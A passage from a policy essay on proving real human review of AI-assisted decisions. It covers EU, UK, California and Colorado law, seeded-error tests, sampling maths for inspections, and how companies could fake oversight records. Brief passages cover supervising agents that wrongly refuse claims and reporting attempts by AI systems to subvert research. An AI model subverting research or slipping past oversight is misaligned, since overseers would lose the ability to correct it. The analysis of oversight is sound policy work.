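Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues accept that if a pilot found few gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. It would help to add a control group of staff who explain a contribution they had no part in, after the usual short notice, without the auditors knowing who is in the group. If the control group passed as often as the people who had approved the work, a pass would be no evidence that the approvers had understood the work when they approved it.

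## What regulators can require and check

An AI company can decline a comprehension audit, but laws on automated decisions already bind many organisations, and how most of these laws apply depends partly on what a person did. Real human involvement often frees an organisation from some of its duties, so organisations have a reason to overstate it and regulators need a way to check. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report by LOTI and Shoosmiths, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Review helps determine whether a decision was "solely automated", and it can be a duty in itself, for instance when someone contests a decision. The two roles need separate records, because a careful review on appeal is not evidence that anyone looked at the case before the first refusal.

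### Four legal tests for an automated decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" when that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

In its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice limited how far the word "solely" exempts systems that leave the final decision to a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court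 that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

The most useful log would record each score alongside the decision the bank then made. A field naming the loan officer would be weak evidence that the officer made the decision. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, because the officers might have refused the same applicants without seeing a score. A bank that wanted to argue this could have officers record their own decisions on a random sample of applications before seeing the scores.

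In the United Kingdom, Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act lets organisations automate a wider range of significant decisions, provided that people can learn about a decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. It keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Most of the Act's data protection changes were in force by February 2026, according to a business guide also titled *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

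In *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, the law firm Kennedys advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that defines "meaningful". Until then, an approval click shows only that somebody was present. A record of what the reviewer opened, how long they had and how often they changed the outcome would be much better evidence.

**California.** The state's rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to Wilson Elser's *California's ADMT Regulations*. That part applies only if technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output without human involvement. As quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a reviewer counts as involved only if they:

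- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

Training records would be evidence for the first condition, and a register of permissions would be evidence for the third. The second is the hardest to prove. A log showing that the reviewer opened the file supports it, and an approval after two seconds counts against it. Doctors who signed denials in batches, as former Cigna employees described, would have had the authority but probably failed the second condition.

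If a reviewer fails the test, the business must still describe that person's role to consumers, according to the National Law Review. But a business that believes its reviewers pass can treat the technology as outside these rules, so the regulator may never hear of it.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before most of its duties took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The main test is whether the technology's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending an answer.

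The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado, unlike California, has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. A log of human approvals is therefore no defence. ZwillGen thinks a company might still argue that its system has no material influence if a reviewer examines every output and its inputs and applies independent judgement. A decide-first sample would test that argument by showing whether the AI's answer changes outcomes.

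Human review matters in Colorado mainly after a refusal or another adverse outcome, when the consumer can ask for "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overrule the decision, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". A seeded test measures something close to that last condition.

| Law | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
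|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR and SCHUFA | Each score or recommendation matched to the final decision, with a sample where people answered first | The name of the person who signed |
| UK | What the reviewer opened, how long they had and what they changed | An approval click |
| California | Training, authority and the information reviewed in each case | An approval rate |
| Colorado, for the first decision | The AI's version and recommendation, and whether the outcome would have differed without it | A record that a person approved |
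| Colorado, for a later review | The primary evidence the reviewer examined, and their catch rate on seeded errors | A second approval of the same AI summary |

Colorado's law has wide exclusions. It does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, as long as they produce no recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. This exclusion might well cover a summary that omitted the plumber's note about a leak. The law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so a bank could argue that an AI's fraud marker is not a consequential decision even if it leads to a refusal.

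Colorado's new law would also have little effect on the imaginary claims desk. If an insurer is subject to the state's separate rules on insurance algorithms, Colorado treats its insurance business as complying with the new law. The law also exempts most organisations covered by HIPAA from its main duties, except in employment decisions. Health insurers are generally in that group, so a case like Cigna's would mostly fall outside the law.

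### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The GDPR applies to particular decisions, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that help make them. The Act's strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many used to choose job applicants, assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for handling household claims aren't on the list, but the same insurer could be subject to these duties if it used AI to screen job applicants.

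Four articles concern logs and oversight:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
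- Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. For high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

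Article 12 lists purposes for the logs, such as detecting risks and monitoring how the system works, but for most systems it doesn't require them to identify who decided. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where the logs must identify the people who verified each result. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

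For other systems, a company could keep six months of flawless logs without recording whether an overseer ever looked at a case. A stop button that nobody has pressed in a year would not prove oversight either. Records of who had oversight, their training and any times they intervened would be better evidence.

Six months is also too short to detect a gradual shift. Colorado's law requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years after each decision. It suggests keeping version identifiers and lists of software changes, which would help show when a shift happened, but doesn't specifically mention records of what a reviewer saw or did.

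### An inspection scheme in five parts

None of these laws requires a company to measure how many wrong proposals its reviewers catch. A regulator could fill this gap by imposing five duties, most of which use records a careful deployer would want anyway.

Regulators can require the deployer to keep a **register of consequential decisions**. The register lists each type of decision that materially affects people, how many of these decisions the deployer made that year, who may make them, and which AI system takes part. The deployer must define the types by their effect on the person, because otherwise it could split one refusal into a classification, a routing step and a letter, and describe each as routine.

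Regulators can require the deployer to keep a full decision record for each case, like the one for the claim with the blurred receipt. Keeping records for three years, the period Colorado uses, would usually leave time for appeals and for comparisons between years.

Regulators can require deployers to report the results of seeded tests, in which the deployer plants known errors in its reviewers' queues. The report should state how many errors were planted, how many the reviewers stopped and how many good proposals they rejected, with a separate figure for serious errors. If reviewers stop very few of the serious errors, the deployer should have to count those decisions as automated and accept the legal duties that follow.

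**Random inspection.** An inspector chooses past cases from the full list and checks whether the review was genuine.

**Confidential aggregates.** Companies report sensitive totals to government, which publishes figures only for the industry as a whole.

Existing reports contain much less. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* describes what businesses must submit about their privacy risk assessments, including contact details, the period covered, and how many assessments they conducted or updated for each type of activity. These counts would be the same whether reviewers read every file or none. The agency also deleted draft wording about evaluating the need for human involvement.

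Colorado and Britain might be able to introduce parts of the scheme without a new act. Colorado's attorney general may issue rules that clarify "materially influence", including presumptions and "objective indicators". A large gap between the decisions people make before and after seeing the AI's answer would be a natural indicator. In Britain, secondary legislation on meaningful human involvement could specify what a reviewer must examine.

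### What 300 clean cases show

Suppose an inspector chooses 300 cases at random from those the insurer labels as human-reviewed and finds that every review was genuine. If 1% of all such reviews were not genuine, the chance of this result would be

chance of a clean sample = (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 4.9%

The inspector can therefore be about 95% confident that more than 99% of the reviews were genuine. At a desk where handlers review 12,000 claims a year, more than 100 claims could still go without a genuine review.

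The size of the company hardly matters. The same 300 cases would support the same conclusion for an insurer with 12 million reviews. What matters is how small a problem the inspector wants to rule out:

| To rule out this share of non-genuine reviews | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of all reviews may contain few of the decisions people care about most. If one reviewed case in ten is a refusal, a sample of 300 will include about 30 refusals. Even if all 30 had a genuine review, up to about 9.5% of all refusals could have gone without one. An inspector who mainly cares about refusals should sample 300 refusals.

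The inspector also has to recognise reviews that aren't genuine, and the records alone may not be enough, because a handler can open a photograph without paying attention to it. The inspector should read the file, compare it with what the handler saw, and ask the handler to explain recent cases. If these checks caught only half of the non-genuine reviews, 300 clean cases would rule out rates above 2% rather than above 1%.

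Regulators should not require a sample with no failures. If an insurer's handlers fail to review properly in only one case in 500, a sample of 300 cases will still contain at least one failure about 45% of the time. One failure in 300 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, so the inspector should report that range and penalize only rates that are clearly too high.

Serious failures are much easier to find. In an earlier example, handlers at the claims desk reviewed 1,000 claims a month and approved 400 of them without opening any document. If the desk labelled all 1,000 as human-reviewed, a sample of ten would include at least one of those 400 more than 99% of the time.

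At 20 minutes a case, an inspection of 300 cases takes 100 hours. Colorado's law gives the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department will need another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or roughly 800 hours. That is enough for eight inspections if the employee did nothing else. With 1,000 companies to cover, the department would inspect each one about once in 125 years. Checking 59 cases per inspection instead of 300 would shorten that to about once in 25 years, which is still too rare to worry many companies. A regulator would need more staff, independent inspectors paid for by the companies, or a way to choose the companies most likely to have a problem.

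### How a company could game the scheme

A company that wanted to appear well supervised could manipulate any one of these records fairly easily. It is harder to manipulate several of them consistently:

| What the company could do | What would catch it |
|---|---|
| Leave embarrassing cases off the list | Matching the list to payments, refusal letters and complaints |
| Have handlers open files and wait before they approve | Seeded errors, and questions about recent cases |
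| Plant only obvious errors | Seeds that the inspector writes or chooses |
| Warn handlers when a test is coming | Unannounced seeds, and a comparison of review times on test days and other days |
| Tell handlers to reject more of everything | The share of good proposals they reject |
| Call a recommendation a summary | Reading a sample of summaries to see whether they point to one answer |
| Review carefully only during an inspection | Choosing cases from earlier months |
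| Rewrite records after a complaint | Copies sent to an independent store when the decision is made |

The inspector has to choose the cases. If the company picks them, the calculation for 300 cases is worthless, because it assumes that every case had the same chance of selection. The company also shouldn't be the only source for the list of cases. Researchers found problems with platforms' public labels for their moderation decisions by comparing the labels with a second set of figures.

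A company could still manipulate human review in a way that is hard to detect, by giving reviewers good evidence and enough time but making clear that often overruling the AI would hurt their careers. The records would look excellent, but reviewers might catch a low share of errors, which could reveal the problem, and confidential interviews might explain it.

### The dispute over mandatory approval

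In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic argued against rules that prescribe how people must interact with AI, such as a requirement to approve every action. It said such rules would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company wants regulation to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

The low catch rate in the experiment with paid testers supports this argument where commands are routine. If handlers at the claims desk had to approve every tool call, they would spend time on look-ups and have less left for refusals.

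But Anthropic drew its conclusion from coding, and notes in the same study that it may not apply elsewhere. People can test and compare software before they release it. Where checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it, Anthropic thinks supervision may change more slowly or take another form. Anthropic also acknowledged in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that less human oversight leaves agents more room to misread what users want.

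Anthropic's recommendation conflicts less with existing law than it seems to. The AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene in a high-risk system, which is close to what Anthropic recommends. Apart from its rule on biometric matches, the Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output. The GDPR and California's rules concern decisions about people, so an agent could make 20 tool calls while processing a claim and need a person only for the decision to refuse it.

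The harder problem is how quickly a person can intervene:

decisions made before anyone intervenes = decisions per hour × hours until someone notices

If an agent refuses a claim every two minutes and a supervisor checks its work once an hour, up to 30 customers may be wrongly refused before the supervisor steps in, even though the supervisor could have intervened at any time.

A regulator could address this without requiring approval of every action. It could require a delay before serious and irreversible decisions take effect, such as 24 hours between a refusal and the letter announcing it. It could also require a drill in which an inspector plants a run of wrongful refusals, blocks the letters, and measures how long the supervisor takes to stop the agent. A company could use approvals, alerts or automated checks, as long as somebody stopped the agent in time.

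Some decisions should have a person's approval even if the drill goes well. A customer accused of fraud, for example, has good reason to want somebody to read the evidence before any decision. For those cases, the regulator should require approval and test whether the approver catches errors, because requiring approval alone would recreate the arrangement at Cigna.

### Confidential reporting by AI companies

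Random samples don't suit AI companies' own most consequential decisions, because each company makes so few. An inspector could examine every decision to start a large training run, but the records would contain valuable secrets. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. They suggest starting with four of their metrics:

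- AI's part in high-stakes decisions, which could expose a company's strategy;
- attempts by AI systems to subvert research, which could expose weaknesses and damage confidence in its products;
- how the company divides its computing power, which competitors could use to judge its resources;
- computing's share of research spending, which is somewhat less sensitive.

The argument for keeping reports confidential is that companies will otherwise disclose very little, or only what flatters them. A government needs the information before it can decide, for example, whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. California's law on frontier AI already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, but that description could stay the same for years while AI's role in decisions grew.

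An industry average can hide the company that matters most. If AI writes the options for 10% of high-stakes decisions at four companies and 60% at a fifth, the simple average is 20%. Government should therefore receive each company's figures and publish the average.

Confidentiality also makes false figures harder to detect, since outsiders can't compare them with anything. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate the numbers or collect the data themselves with a standard method. A standard method would also make companies easier to compare, because two companies may define a high-stakes decision differently. Without either safeguard, a government may receive figures chosen to make the companies look good.

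### Privacy, surveillance and cost

Decision records contain information about customers' health, money and family life, and keeping them for three years means a theft would expose more data. The deployer can reduce the risk by limiting who can open the records and letting inspectors read them on its premises. Regulators need only totals for most purposes. Some risk remains, but a customer who wants to contest a refusal may have no case if the insurer has deleted the evidence.

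The objection from staff is stronger. The scheme records which files handlers open and how long they take, and a manager could use the same data to punish slow workers. That would be unfair and would damage oversight, because handlers who fear for their jobs will work faster. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about software that tracks how AI researchers spend their time. California's rules require a risk assessment for certain automated processing based on systematic observation of employees, so some businesses might have to assess the privacy risks of checking whether people really review decisions.

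A regulator could forbid employers to use the records for discipline or individual targets, require them to tell staff what they record, and publish results only for teams. It could also rely more on seeded tests, which measure how well people review without tracking every click. But an employer that holds the data may still misuse it, so staff need a way to complain to someone outside the company.

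The work would be modest for a large insurer. Seeded tests would take about 45 hours of its handlers' time, and the inspection would take another 100 hours of work, in addition to preparing the tests and connecting the records. A small landlord who uses AI to rank tenants may make only 20 decisions a year, too few for a meaningful test. For such users, it makes more sense for the vendor to test the product with reviewers from many customers and for each landlord to keep only simple records.

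A company can also avoid much of the cost by admitting that the AI decides. It would then tell customers, offer a real appeal and stop paying people to approve cases they don't examine. British law now permits this more broadly than the GDPR does, and California allows it with notice and, in many cases, a right to opt out. The company would still need decision records and checks on the AI's accuracy, but it would no longer have to prove that its reviewers actually examined the cases.
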